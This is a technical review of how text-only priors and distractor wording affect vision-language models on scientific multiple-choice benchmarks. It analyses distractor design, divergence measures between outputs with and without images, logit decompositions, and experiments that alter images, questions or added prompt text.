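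*MAC* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses journal covers, each paired with a short text that explains the picture. The model must choose the correct text from four, all from the same journal. In one version, the distractors are the texts most similar to the cover image, and in the other they are the texts most similar to the correct text. Three embedding models measure the similarity, and each contributes one distractor.

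The embedding models scored only 16 to 24% when matching covers to texts, below the 25% expected by chance, but this doesn't show that the questions are hard for other models. When the distractors are the texts most similar to the cover, each embedding model's options include the wrong text it ranks highest. It can be right only if it ranks the correct text above every other text from the journal. A small test with people was also inconclusive. Five volunteers answered questions about 20 covers and scored 80% with random distractors and 76% with similar ones, a difference of four answers in a hundred.

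The pictures in all three benchmarks are supposed to supply the deciding evidence, but some of that evidence is printed text. Roberts and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash only the words and numbers that a text-recognition program had read from each figure. It scored 48.0% on the computer science questions, compared with 74.4% when it saw the figures. On MAC, Jiang and colleagues covered the printed text with white blocks, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75.1% to 64.8%. It returned to 75.5% when they put the same text in the prompt, so the blocks had done little harm beyond hiding the words. A model can do fairly well on these benchmarks by reading labels, without understanding what the picture shows.

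### A strong preference can leave blind accuracy at chance

Suppose a benchmark takes four captions from one article and picks at random which of the four figures to show. The options are the same whichever figure it picks, so the model's text-only prior is the same too. Averaged over the four possible keys, the probability that this prior gives to the key is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{c} p_{\text{txt}}(c) = \frac{1}{4}.$$

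This holds for every possible prior. A model that assigned a probability of 0.91 to one caption in each item would score 25% without the images, the same as a model with no preference, but the caption it preferred would be a distractor three times out of four. A blind score at chance shows that the text doesn't reveal the correct answer, but the text may still influence the model's answers.

MMSci's whole-figure questions come close to this design. They would lose the balance if the figures used as keys differed systematically from the rest, for example if the key were usually an article's first figure.

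SciFIBench lacks this balance. Its distractors resemble the key but needn't resemble one another, so the key tends to be the option most like the rest, which would help a model that favours the most typical option. But SciFIBench also favours questions that models had failed, which works in the opposite direction because it favours items whose text misled them. Only running models without the images could show which effect is larger. MAC has the same imbalance in the version whose distractors are the texts most similar to the key.

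### Five items on which the model chose a distractor

Roh and colleagues describe one item from each of the five benchmarks they used. The SciFIBench item comes from an economics paper about income and survey answers. The paper simulates data under two settings of a parameter, ρ. When ρ is 0, the plot shows the true relationship, in which the response falls as income rises. When ρ is 1, the data show a misleading rise. The figure carries the label ρ = 0 and a falling line. In plain words, the options are:

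- A (the key): the case ρ = 0, where the plot shows the true negative effect of income, with regression results from 10,000 simulated observations on the right
- B: the case ρ = 1, where the regression shows a misleading positive association
- C: the average response against income, comparing ρ = 0 with ρ = 1, with a misleading upward slope on the right
- D: the case ρ = 0, with a smoothed curve through 10,000 simulated observations
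- E: a mathematical result on an unrelated subject

| Item | Distractor, text only | Distractor, with image | Key, text only | Key, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFIBench | 0.92 | 0.52 | almost 0 | 0.40 |
| MMSci | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

*Probabilities of the chosen distractor and the key, from Roh and colleagues. The chosen distractor is option C in both items.*

Without the figure, the other four SciFIBench options shared a probability of 0.08, so C was at least 11.5 times as likely as the correct answer, a lead of at least 2.4 logits. With the figure, C had a probability of 0.52 and the correct answer 0.40, a lead of 0.3 logits. The figure therefore moved the model at least 2.2 logits towards the correct answer, but C stayed slightly ahead. In the earlier MMSci item about DNA marks in embryos, the image moved the model by a similar amount, but the wrong answer's lead without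 the image was larger. The model therefore used the image in both cases.

The MAC item shows the cover of an environmental journal, with large round ponds among green coastal vegetation. The correct answer, B, is about mangrove forests lost to shrimp farming and the potential for restoring them. The model chose A, about drought and unfair water rights in California. The other two options are about an algal bloom and about young people and climate change. Without the cover, the model favoured A even more strongly and gave the correct answer almost no probability.

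The two remaining items have nothing to do with science. In one from MMStar, the picture shows people photographing a Christmas tree in a plaza, but the model chose "A group of people taking pictures of a statue in a plaza". In one from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, the picture shows taekwondo practice, but the model chose a description of a man fishing. A distractor therefore does not need scientific content to attract the model.

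Roh and colleagues selected all five items to demonstrate their correction method. In each, the model first chose a distractor that it had also favoured without the image, and the correction changed its choice to the right answer. The examples show that this kind of error occurs, but not how often. Their main tests also used small open models, and a larger model might read the pictures better.

### What might make the distractor attractive

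A model could favour a distractor for several reasons. The distractor may be true in general but not describe the figure. It may use phrases that are common in the model's training text. It may be more specific or more complete than the other options, or it may share words with them and so look like the most typical one.

| Possible cause | SciFIBench | MMSci | MAC | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
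| True in general | No, it describes a particular plot | Yes, but so is option D | Yes, but so is the key | Does not apply |
| Common in training text | Unknown | Plausible | Unknown | Plausible |
| More specific or complete | Covers both settings, but with less detail than the key | No, the key is more specific | Yes, it is the longest and most detailed | No, it is as detailed as the key |
| Shares words with other options | No more than the key does | Less than the key does | More than the key does | No more than the key does |

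*How well each cause fits the preferred distractor, judged from the wording of the options in Roh and colleagues.*

No single cause fits all four items. In the MMSci item, C describes a known pattern in early mouse embryos, so its general truth may help explain why the model favored it. That can't be the whole explanation, because D is also a general statement, about the same DNA mark in rabbits and cattle, and the model gave C at least 18 times as much probability as D.

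Roh and colleagues attribute the model's preference for C in the SciFIBench item to its "plausible scientific terminology". But A, B, C and D use much the same terms, apparently because they come from the same paper, so terminology could explain why the model rejected E but not why it preferred C to A. Coverage is a better candidate, since C is the only caption that mentions both settings, and someone who can't see which one the figure shows has a reason to bet on it. The MMSci question may also favor a broad caption, since it asks which one describes the "whole figure" and C makes a broader claim than the correct answer.

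In the MAC item, the preferred option has 44 words and the others have between 24 and 33, so the model's usual preference for long options might be enough to explain the choice. In the MMSci item, the distractor has one word fewer than the key but eight more characters. That difference is too small to explain a ratio of 23 to 1.

The MMStar item comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its preferred distractor and its key are identical except that the distractor has "a statue" and the key has "a Christmas tree". The two options therefore have almost the same length, grammar and word overlap with the other options. The remaining explanation is that people probably photograph statues in plazas, or write about them, more often than Christmas trees.

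Another possible explanation is that the model favors certain option letters. The preferred distractor is C in both items with published probabilities and A in the other three. Five selected items can't establish a letter preference, but the descriptions of these items don't mention any test with the options in another order. Part of the 0.92 probability for the SciFIBench distractor may therefore come from its being option C rather than from its content, which could be tested by moving it to another position.

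### How often the options occur in text

Frequency in training text is the hardest of these causes to judge by reading the options. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) measured something close to this frequency for exam questions without images. For each question, they combined the answer options, without the question itself, into one search query and retrieved the five most relevant passages from a large collection of text. They then assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. An option's prevalence is its share of the five passages.

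If the correct answer tends to be the most prevalent option, a test-taker could beat chance by always choosing the most prevalent one. The table shows how well this rule works with passages from Wikipedia, for the original distractors and for replacements written by two language models.

| Question set | Chance | Original distractors | Distractors by Qwen3-80B | Distractors by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
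| Biopsychology, three options | 33.3 | 34.2 | 42.0 | 33.2 |
| Biopsychology, four options | 25.0 | 30.9 | 38.5 | 25.9 |
| Immunopharmacology | 25.0 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 26.2 |
| SciQ, general science | 25.0 | 34.0 | 39.0 | 19.4 |

*Accuracy in percent from always choosing the most prevalent option, from Zotos and colleagues.*

The 9-point gain on more than 900 SciQ questions is far too large to be luck. The 2.4-point gain on immunopharmacology could be luck, though the correct answers also had a higher average share of passages there. The correct answers were more prevalent than the original distractors in Wikipedia and textbooks, but not consistently in a broader collection that included news and forum posts.

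Favouring common options would therefore raise a model's score on such exam questions. In MMSci's caption-matching questions, a distractor is the correct caption of another figure in the same article, so there is no general reason for the key to be the more common option. A model that had learned the habit elsewhere would gain nothing from it on average, and would lose points whenever its preference for a common caption outweighed the evidence in the figure.

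That account is plausible but untested, because Zotos and colleagues measured how prevalent the options are and did not measure which ones models choose. Students' results do not support it, because the prevalence of the correct answer, measured without the question, was unrelated to how many students got a question right. But students and language models learn differently, so this is weak evidence about models.

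Their work also gives a reason to distrust intuitions about which option is familiar. They asked 106 people which of several terms the general public would recognise most widely. The answers did not match how prevalent the terms were in Wikipedia, and on some question sets the more prevalent terms seemed less recognisable. People often leave out what everyone knows. For example, Zotos and colleagues note from earlier research that "green banana" occurs more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in a large collection of books. It is therefore risky to assume from reading the MMSci options that C is the most common in print.

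Applying the same measure to captions would help, but it could still confuse a general caption with a common one. A general passage about DNA marks in embryos will probably resemble the most general caption more than it resembles a caption about a particular gene, so the general caption would count as prevalent even if its own claim were rare. Counting exact phrases would avoid this problem but miss the same claim when it is worded differently.

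### An experiment that could separate the causes

None of the studies cited here varies the terminology of an option while keeping everything else about it the same. The nearest ones change several things at once:

- Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, had GPT-4o write five types of distractor, including misunderstood concepts and misread images. Leaving out any one type made questions from the MMMU benchmark easier, raising the average accuracy of four models from 40.7% to between 42.7 and 44.2%. The differences between types are too small to rank them, and the types differ in content as well as wording.
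- Roberts and colleagues labelled a randomly chosen wrong caption as correct. Accuracy fell for every model they tested this way, so text can draw a model to a wrong caption even when the figure is there. But a false label is a direct hint, unlike a plausible caption.
- Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, rewrote the text that accompanied an image so that the two contradicted each other, including in physics and chemistry questions. This changed the facts that the model received and not the style of the answer options.

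A matched design would start from real items and make several versions of the attractive distractor, each with one property changed. For example, it could start from the MMSci item, whose distractor is, in plain words, "5hmC appears mainly in the paternal genome of early mouse embryos".

| Property | Change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| General truth | Replace "appears mainly in" with "is largely absent from" | Subject, technical terms and approximate length |
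| Common phrasing | Replace "paternal genome" with a rarer equivalent, such as "sperm-derived genome" | The claim and its level of detail |
| Specificity | Remove "early mouse", or name an exact stage of development | The main claim |
| Shared words | Reword options A and D so that they have fewer words in common with C | Option C and the key |
| Letter and position | Rotate the options | All the wording |

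For each version, the tester would run the model without the image and calculate how far the distractor leads the key:

$$d = \ell_{\text{txt}}(\text{distractor}) - \ell_{\text{txt}}(\text{key}).$$

A property's effect is the change in $d$ between the original and edited versions, averaged over several orders of the options. A difference in logits is a better measure than the distractor's probability, which also changes whenever another option becomes more or less attractive. Repeating the runs with the image would show whether the property still matters when the model has evidence against the distractor.

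Even small edits can change two properties at once. Replacing "paternal" with "maternal" would be the simplest way to make the MMSci distractor false, but it would also make the distractor more like the key, which contains "maternal genome". Truth and frequency are especially hard to separate, because people write true statements more often than false ones. The tester could compare findings published after the model's training, which are true but rare in its training text, with popular misconceptions, which are false but common. If the model preferred the misconceptions, frequency would be the better explanation.

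A specialist would have to confirm that every edited distractor is still wrong for its figure and still reads like a caption. The items should be a random sample of the benchmark, not only those on which the model failed. Failures depend partly on accidents of wording, so almost any rewrite of a distractor that happened to score 0.92 would tend to lower its score. Neutral rewrites that keep all the listed properties would measure this effect, and only a drop larger than theirs would be evidence for one of the causes.

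## Comparing the model's preferences with and without the image, item by item

A model that prefers a distractor without the image may keep, weaken or drop that preference when it sees the image. Accuracy measures only whether the final answer was right. With an open model, a tester can read the probabilities of all the options in both runs and measure how far the image moved them on each item. Roh and colleagues did this and found that wrong answers tend to lie closer to the text-only prior than right ones. They take this as a sign that the text misleads the model, but the same pattern could arise if the prior caused none of the errors.

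### Measuring how far the image moves the model

The tester runs the same prompt with and without the image and converts the option letters' logits into probabilities each time. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) treats all the options as equally likely whenever their combined score falls below a threshold, to avoid exaggerating faint preferences when a model is close to refusing.

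Let $P$ be the distribution with the image and $Q$ the text-only prior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c) \ln \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical. It has two awkward properties. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result, and the result is infinite if $Q$ gives no probability to an option that $P$ considers possible. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = (P + Q)/2$:

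$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat and the largest possible value is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. Roh and colleagues give probabilities for only two of the options in the MMSci item about DNA marks in embryos, so the other two share a row here.

| Option | With image, $P$ | Text only, $Q$ | Average, $M$ |
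|---|---|---|---|
| C (distractor) | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.815 |
| B (key) | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.140 |
| A and D together | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

The first half of the calculation is

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = 0.72 \ln \tfrac{0.72}{0.815} + 0.24 \ln \tfrac{0.24}{0.14} + 0.04 \ln \tfrac{0.04}{0.045} \approx 0.035.$$

The same sum for $Q$ gives 0.055, and the average of the two is about 0.045 nats, or 7% of the maximum. Combining A and D can only lower the result. If the image had moved all the probability on A and D from one to the other, the divergence would be 0.076, which is still small.

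The divergence can be small even when the image has a considerable effect. In this item, the image cut the odds in favour of C from 23:1 to 3:1. The divergence also doesn't show which option gained probability. It would be just as large if the image had moved the same amount of probability from C to another distractor.

Other studies have used different distances or comparisons. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) used the JS divergence to compare an image captioning system's outputs for the correct image and for a wrong one. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) uses the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.22 for the MMSci item. That study removed the image partway through a model's written reasoning and found that the distance fell sharply as the reasoning grew longer. The model may have been relying less on the image, or the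 text it had already written may have described what it needed. Roh and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by requiring the model to give its answer letter immediately.

### Right answers lie further from the prior

Roh and colleagues calculated the JS divergence for each item and grouped the items by whether the model answered correctly with the image. On all five benchmarks (MAC, SciFIBench, MMSci, MMBench and MMStar), the correct answers had higher divergences overall and a higher median. They conclude that distance from the text-only prior is a better sign of visual reasoning than the model's confidence. They show the result as curves and don't say how well the distance separates right from wrong answers on individual items.

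A related study suggests that comparing a model's outputs with and without the image may be a poor way to predict whether its answer is correct. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) gave nine open VLMs the same 1,000 questions, once with the real image and once with a black one. They measured the KL divergence between the two outputs, averaged over the parts of the response where it was largest. Its correlation with correctness was 0.09. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the larger divergence 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

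The two studies aren't directly comparable because Hong and Quan's models wrote out their answers, and some usually refused when the image was black. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, made up an answer for only 1.1% of the black images. For such a model, the measure compares an answer with a refusal, so it reveals little about which answer the text favours.

The divergence was still useful for some models. When Hong and Quan kept only the half of the questions with the highest divergence, accuracy rose by 4.1 points on average, and from 75.1% to 84.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy fell slightly for three of the nine models, so testers who want to use divergence as a warning sign should check that it works for their model.

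### Other explanations for the same pattern

The way a benchmark was built can produce the pattern. When the prior favours a distractor, the model can be right only if the image changes its first choice. In the MMSci item, B would need a divergence of at least 0.14 nats to overtake C, three times the actual value. A wrong answer can have any divergence, including zero. If the prior favoured a distractor on every item, every right answer would have to depart from the prior, however well or badly the model used images.

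Some of the five benchmarks come close to this. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced MMStar, describes removing every question that more than two of eight language models answered correctly using only the text. In MMSci's whole-figure questions, the caption that seems most likely from the text alone should be the correct answer only about a quarter of the time. SciFIBench had no text-only filter, since Roberts and colleagues chose its distractors by similarity.

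It is less clear whether Roh and colleagues used a version of MMBench that had been screened for questions answerable from text alone. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes a check in which people reviewed the questions that most of a group of language models could answer from text, and removed the unsuitable ones. This check applies to a revised version with 3,217 questions. Roh and colleagues list 4,329, so they may have used the earlier version or counted reordered copies of a question separately.

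Separating the items by whether the text-only prior favours the correct answer would test this explanation. When it does, the model can answer correctly with exactly the same preferences it had without the image, but it can answer wrongly only if those preferences change. If the pattern weakens or reverses on these items, much of the overall result comes from the mix of items in the benchmark.

Hard or illegible images are another possible cause. Suppose the text makes four options equally likely. If the model can read the image and gives the key a probability of 0.97, the divergence is 0.32 nats. If it can't read the image, each option stays at 0.25, the divergence is zero, and the model is wrong three times out of four. When it makes these errors, its probabilities match the text-only prior, even though that prior favours no option. Better vision would correct the errors, but removing the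 prior would not.

Researchers can examine a model's internal state to find out whether it failed to encode the image or encoded it but didn't use it. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, did this with Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, such as the birds with a third leg. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the count from the internal state of two Qwen2.5-VL models at each layer. When a model wrongly gave the familiar count, a probe assigned the true count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for the smaller model and 62.5% for the larger one.

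Illegible images therefore can't easily explain all of these errors. But a probe had many chances to succeed, since it could do so at any of many layers, and it can find information that the model never uses. These pictures also test the model's prior knowledge of the subject rather than a text-only prior in the strict sense.

### Right answers that agree with the prior

A model can also use the image without changing its preferences much. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, describe a question about which pest is damaging a rose bud. The photograph shows clusters of small insects typical of aphids, but anyone who knows roses would probably pick aphids from the listed pests without seeing it. A model whose prior already favours aphids will barely change its preferences after identifying the insects, so its divergence will be close to zero.

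To label such items, five people answered each one using only the image and options, and another five used only the question and options. If most people in each group answered correctly, the item was labelled redundant, meaning that either source was enough. Predicting these labels from models' behaviour is hard. The researchers' method used the answers of 14 models, with different parts of the input removed, and an estimate of the information in each item. It matched the human labels on 61% of items, compared with 25% for random guessing.

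Xiu and colleagues instead divide the information behind a model's answers into four parts: what either input provides, what only the image provides, what only the text provides, and what only the two together provide. The first two parts were consistently small across 26 models and four benchmarks. This doesn't show that items answerable from either input are rare, because the image-only run replaced all the text with noise, and a model has little basis for preferring any answer when it sees an image without a question. The estimates also describe whole benchmarks, so they can't classify single items.

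Zhou and colleagues blurred the images from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even outlines disappeared. Depending on the model, 28.7% to 48.1% of answers stayed the same at every step. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is in a photograph, about half of the answers stayed the same. Of these, 93.3% were correct, although overall accuracy fell from 92.7% on the sharp images to 56.8% on the most blurred ones.

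The model may have used the images to give these correct answers. The numbers would look much the same if it had read the sharp images well and answered "no" to every blurred one. The unchanged answers would then be its original "no" answers, which would be accurate because it had seen the sharp images.

Checking which wrong option the model chooses is more informative. If its errors on four-option items were unrelated to the text-only prior, about a third of them would fall on the distractor the model rates highest without the image. A much larger share would link the errors to the prior, but it wouldn't prove that the prior caused them, because the same distractor might also fit the image better than the other two.

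### Splitting the logits into two parts

Roh and colleagues also tried to separate the part of the model's preference that follows the text from the part that does not. They took the logits for an item's options and subtracted their mean, so that only the differences between options remained. Let $m$ be the resulting list of numbers with the image and $t$ the list without it. Then

$$m = \beta t + r, \qquad \beta = \frac{m \cdot t}{t \cdot t}, \qquad r \cdot t = 0.$$

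To compute $m \cdot t$, we multiply the two numbers for each option and add the products. The part $\beta t$ has the same pattern across the options as the text-only logits, scaled by $\beta$. The remainder $r$ is uncorrelated with that pattern.

For the MMSci item, assume that A and D are equally likely in each run. This gives $\beta = 0.87$ and the following values.

| Option | Text only, $t$ | With image, $m$ | Along the text, $\beta t$ | Remainder, $r$ |
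|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (distractor) | 2.58 | 2.07 | 2.26 | −0.19 |
| B (key) | −0.55 | 0.97 | −0.48 | 1.45 |
| A and D, each | −1.02 | −1.52 | −0.89 | −0.63 |

With the image, C still leads B by 1.1 logits, but in the remainder B leads C by 1.6.

The remainder can omit part of the image's contribution. If the image supports the option that the text already favours, its evidence goes into $\beta t$. For example, if $t = (3, -1, -1, -1)$ and $m = (6, -2, -2, -2)$, then $\beta$ is 2 and the remainder is zero, although the image has doubled the first option's lead. The method also can't work for questions with two options, which MMBench includes. Subtracting the mean always makes the two logits equal and opposite, so the remainder is zero.

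### Swapping the image

Roh and colleagues tested whether the remainder depends on what the image shows. They used items whose answers changed under their correction method, which subtracts half of the text-only logits from the logits with the image. In corrected cases, the method turned a wrong answer into the right one, and in harmed cases it did the reverse. The researchers replaced each image with the most similar other image in the benchmark, and then with a random one. Each time, they checked whether the remainder favoured the correct answer over the wrong answer the model had given before or after the correction.

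| Image | Corrected cases | Harmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| True | 80.8 | 17.2 |
| Similar | 58.1 | 17.6 |
| Random | 52.3 | 27.0 |

*Items in which the remainder favours the key, in percent, from Roh and colleagues.*

In corrected cases, the correct answer's average lead in the remainder fell from 0.48 logits with the true image to 0.13 with a similar image and to zero with a random one. The remainder clearly depends on the image. It is harder to tell whether it generally favors the right answer, because the researchers selected these items based on the results with the true image.

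The selection nearly guarantees the high figure for the true image. Suppose that in a corrected case the distractor leads the key by $D$ logits with the image and by $T$ without it. The correction reduces the distractor's lead to $D - T/2$, and this must be negative for the key to win, so $D$ is less than $T/2$. The key's lead in the remainder is

$$\beta T - D > \left(\beta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) T.$$

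Whenever $\beta$ is at least 0.5, the remainder has to favour the key. The 80.8% is therefore partly a result of the arithmetic.

The fall after the swap is also weak evidence that the remainder contains useful information. Even if the remainder varied from image to image independently of the right answer, choosing the items on which it happened to favour the key and then changing the image would bring the share down towards 50%. The harmed cases fit this explanation too, since the remainder usually favoured the wrong answer with the true image and did so less often with a random one. The method corrects more answers than it harms, which is better evidence that the remainder is useful.

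A similar image used as a replacement may also be the picture that a distractor describes, because many distractors in SciFIBench and MAC are the texts of similar pictures. On MAC, the remainder favoured the key in 11.8% of corrected cases with a similar cover and in 35.3% with a random one. This difference is what one would expect if some replacement covers belonged to the distractors, but it may be due to chance, since the percentages fit 2 and 6 items out of only 17.

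An unselected test would avoid these problems:

1. Take a random sample of all the items, whether or not the model answers them correctly.
2. For each item, choose the distractor that the text-only prior favours most, before running the model with any image.
3. Run the model with the true image and with several others, leaving out any image that the distractor describes correctly.
4. Calculate how much larger the key's lead over the distractor is with the true image than with the others.
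5. Average this difference over the whole sample, and report separately the items on which the prior favours the key.

The text-only logits are the same whichever image the model is given, so this comparison doesn't need the split into $\beta t$ and $r$. A positive average would show that the true images move the model towards the correct answers. The prior is most likely to have caused the error on items where the true image moves the model towards the correct answer but the model still chooses the distractor.

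## Changing the image or the wording to test for cause

A wrong answer that matches the text-only prior may still have another cause, such as a figure that the model couldn't read. To find the cause, a tester can change only one part of the item and see whether the answer changes. The model's choice doesn't depend on the image if it stays the same whatever the image shows, while a switch after one phrase changes means that the choice depended on that phrase.

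It helps to predict which option the change should favour, because almost any edit can confuse a model and scatter its errors. If an edit written to favour option C moves answers to C and not to B or D, confusion is a poor explanation. The matched repairs of medical questions met this standard, because answers moved towards the lengthened distractors and away from the untouched ones.

A blind test also changes only one input, but without an image the model may refuse or give a default answer. Keeping an image in the input avoids most of this problem.

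### Rewording the question

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, kept the image and changed the question. They took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks, including charts, documents and everyday scenes. Each image came with an original question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four more:

- Question-Guided: a harder version of the original question
- Subquestion-Guided: a question built from simpler ones about what is visible
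- Multi-Signal: a question that combines the original with simpler ones drawn out in a chat
- Vision-Grounded: a question written from the image alone

If the original wording helped models answer, accuracy should fall on questions whose wording reveals less about the answer. It fell for all eleven VLMs, and all of them scored lowest on the Vision-Grounded questions.

| Model | Original | Multi-Signal | Vision-Grounded | Total loss |
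|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3 | 58.5 | 35.9 | 38.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6 | 54.3 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1 | 49.4 | 33.3 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 58.7 | 42.0 | 27.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 36.1 | 15.9 | 34.3 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 29.1 | 10.0 | 39.8 |

*Accuracy with the image in percent for six of the eleven models, from Singla and colleagues. The last column is the difference in points between the original and Vision-Grounded questions.*

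The six smaller open models lost 32.2 points on average and the four proprietary models lost 32.7, so the losses in points don't support Singla and colleagues' conclusion that open models fall furthest. Most of the open models did keep a smaller share of their original accuracy, but Qwen3.5-9B had the highest Vision-Grounded score of all eleven models.

Removing helpful text probably explains little of the loss. Without the images, the six smaller open models scored only 5 to 9% on the original questions, so text alone can account for at most about 9 points of their original scores, but they lost 25 to 40 points. Text might also help when combined with an image, for example by narrowing down what a blurred shape could be, and a test without images wouldn't detect that. But a simpler explanation is that the new questions are harder.

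There is good evidence that the Vision-Grounded questions are harder. Claude rated the original questions at 2.50 on a five-point scale of difficulty and the Vision-Grounded ones at 4.07. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the generated answers to the Vision-Grounded questions, compared with 12 to 22% for the other types. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 35.9% on Vision-Grounded questions that it had written. The rewording changed what the questions asked as well as how much they hinted at the answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

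The blind scores support the narrower conclusion that these questions need their images. They also make the benchmark poorly suited to studying text-only priors in multiple-choice tests. Scores of 1 to 9% are far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so either most questions had no options or the models often declined to answer.

### Adding a misleading sentence

A better-controlled experiment leaves the question alone and adds a sentence to the prompt. Le Thi Thanh, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpful Text Hurts*, used a photograph of boys building something in the sand. The question asks what they are doing, and the options are building castles (the key), tunneling, fighting and eating. The added text was one of five kinds:

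- Accurate: the boys are building a sand structure
- Off the question: it is a cloudy day, with seabirds overhead
- Contradictory: the boys are flying a kite
- Redirecting: the boys are wrestling and shoving each other
- Irrelevant: a passage from Wikipedia on another subject

The important comparison is between the kite and wrestling statements, which are both false, though only the wrestling statement supports one of the answer options. For each item, the researchers picked a wrong option at random as the target. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a sentence that implied the target without naming it, and two people checked it. This sentence was about as long as the accurate text. The prompt included a warning to the model that the extra information could be inaccurate.

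They tested six open models on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. These are the results for A-OKVQA, a set of four-option questions about photographs.

| Model | No added text | Contradictory | Redirecting | Chose the target | Share of errors on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82.7 | 83.2 | 67.4 | 23.5 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.2 | 84.8 | 66.3 | 26.1 | 77 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.6 | 16.8 | 66 |
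| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.3 | 87.8 | 75.5 | 18.2 | 74 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 82.8 | 81.9 | 46.6 | 46.8 | 88 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 85.2 | 85.2 | 56.3 | 37.2 | 85 |

*The first three columns of figures give accuracy in percent, and the fourth gives the share of all answers that were the target when the text was redirecting, from Le Thi Thanh and colleagues. The last column is calculated from their figures.*

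Contradictory text changed accuracy by less than a point, while redirecting text lowered it by 10 to 36 points. Between 66 and 88% of the errors fell on the target, a randomly chosen distractor, compared with about a third expected if the added text had no effect. The models had answered most of these questions correctly without the added text, so illegible images can't explain the new errors. This is strong evidence that text can cause a model to choose a particular wrong option when the image is present.

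The difference between the two kinds of false text is harder to interpret. On A-OKVQA, contradictory text averaged 6 tokens and redirecting text 13, so the redirecting text may have been more persuasive partly because it was more detailed. Length may also help explain the largest drop, from 89.9% to 35.9% for InternVL3.5-8B on ScienceQA, where the redirecting text averaged 53 tokens. But length alone wouldn't explain why the errors concentrated on the target.

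The experiment also tests the effect of supplied text, not a preference the model already had. The prompt described the sentence as based on the image, so a model that relied on it misjudged a source. In the MMSci item about DNA marks, nobody told the model that caption C was true.

*VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by prior knowledge from errors caused by misleading text by giving each a different wrong answer. Suppose a picture shows a drone with eight propellers, and the prompt falsely claims that there are six. A model that relies on prior knowledge will answer four, while one that follows the prompt will answer six. A control question, without the image or the false claim, checks that the model's default answer is four. In most of the 11 open VLMs tested on the benchmark's 300 samples, prior knowledge caused more errors than misleading text. Within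 the Qwen3-VL family, larger models followed the misleading text less often, but their reliance on prior knowledge didn't fall steadily with size.

This is a reason not to extend the A-OKVQA results to large models, since the largest model tested there had 8 billion parameters. It also suggests that a model that resists false captions may still be swayed by its own priors.

### Images that contradict common knowledge

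To test those expectations, researchers can keep the question and change the picture so that the expected answer is wrong. Vo and colleagues did this with altered pictures of animals and logos. Before running the models, they recorded the answer that common knowledge would suggest for each picture. Averaged over the seven kinds of subject, 75.7% of the models' answers matched the recorded answer and 7.25% were wrong in some other way. When shown a puma with five legs and asked how many it had, all five models answered that it had four, and all five answered yes when asked whether the animal had four legs.

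More than nine in ten errors therefore matched the predicted answer. The models might still have been wrong without the expectation. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the pictures, so that the subject was harder to recognise, and asked the same questions again.

| Answer | With background | Without background |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.1 | 38.1 |
| Matches common knowledge | 75.7 | 35.1 |
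| Other error | 7.3 | 26.7 |

*Average percentage of answers across five models, from Vo and colleagues. The last figure in the right-hand column is the remainder.*

The share of expected answers fell by about 41 percentage points, but only half of that drop became correct answers, and the rest became different errors. An error can therefore match the prior even when the model would have miscounted anyway. The accuracy gain may also have more than one cause, because the researchers cropped some of the pictures, which could have made the details easier to see.

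Another of their tests used grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. The researchers invented the patterns, so the models couldn't have known the answers from the internet. Accuracy was still only 22.4%, and 43.5% of the answers matched the pattern in the neighbouring cells. An expected answer can therefore come from the image itself rather than from a text-only prior.

ViLP, a 2025 benchmark, comes closer to testing the influence of text because its questions include a distracting statement. Vo and colleagues list its best result as 70.0%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 20.25% for the best model on their own pictures. This difference doesn't show that a distracting statement is the weaker influence, because ViLP mainly asks models to identify things, while Vo and colleagues mostly ask them to count.

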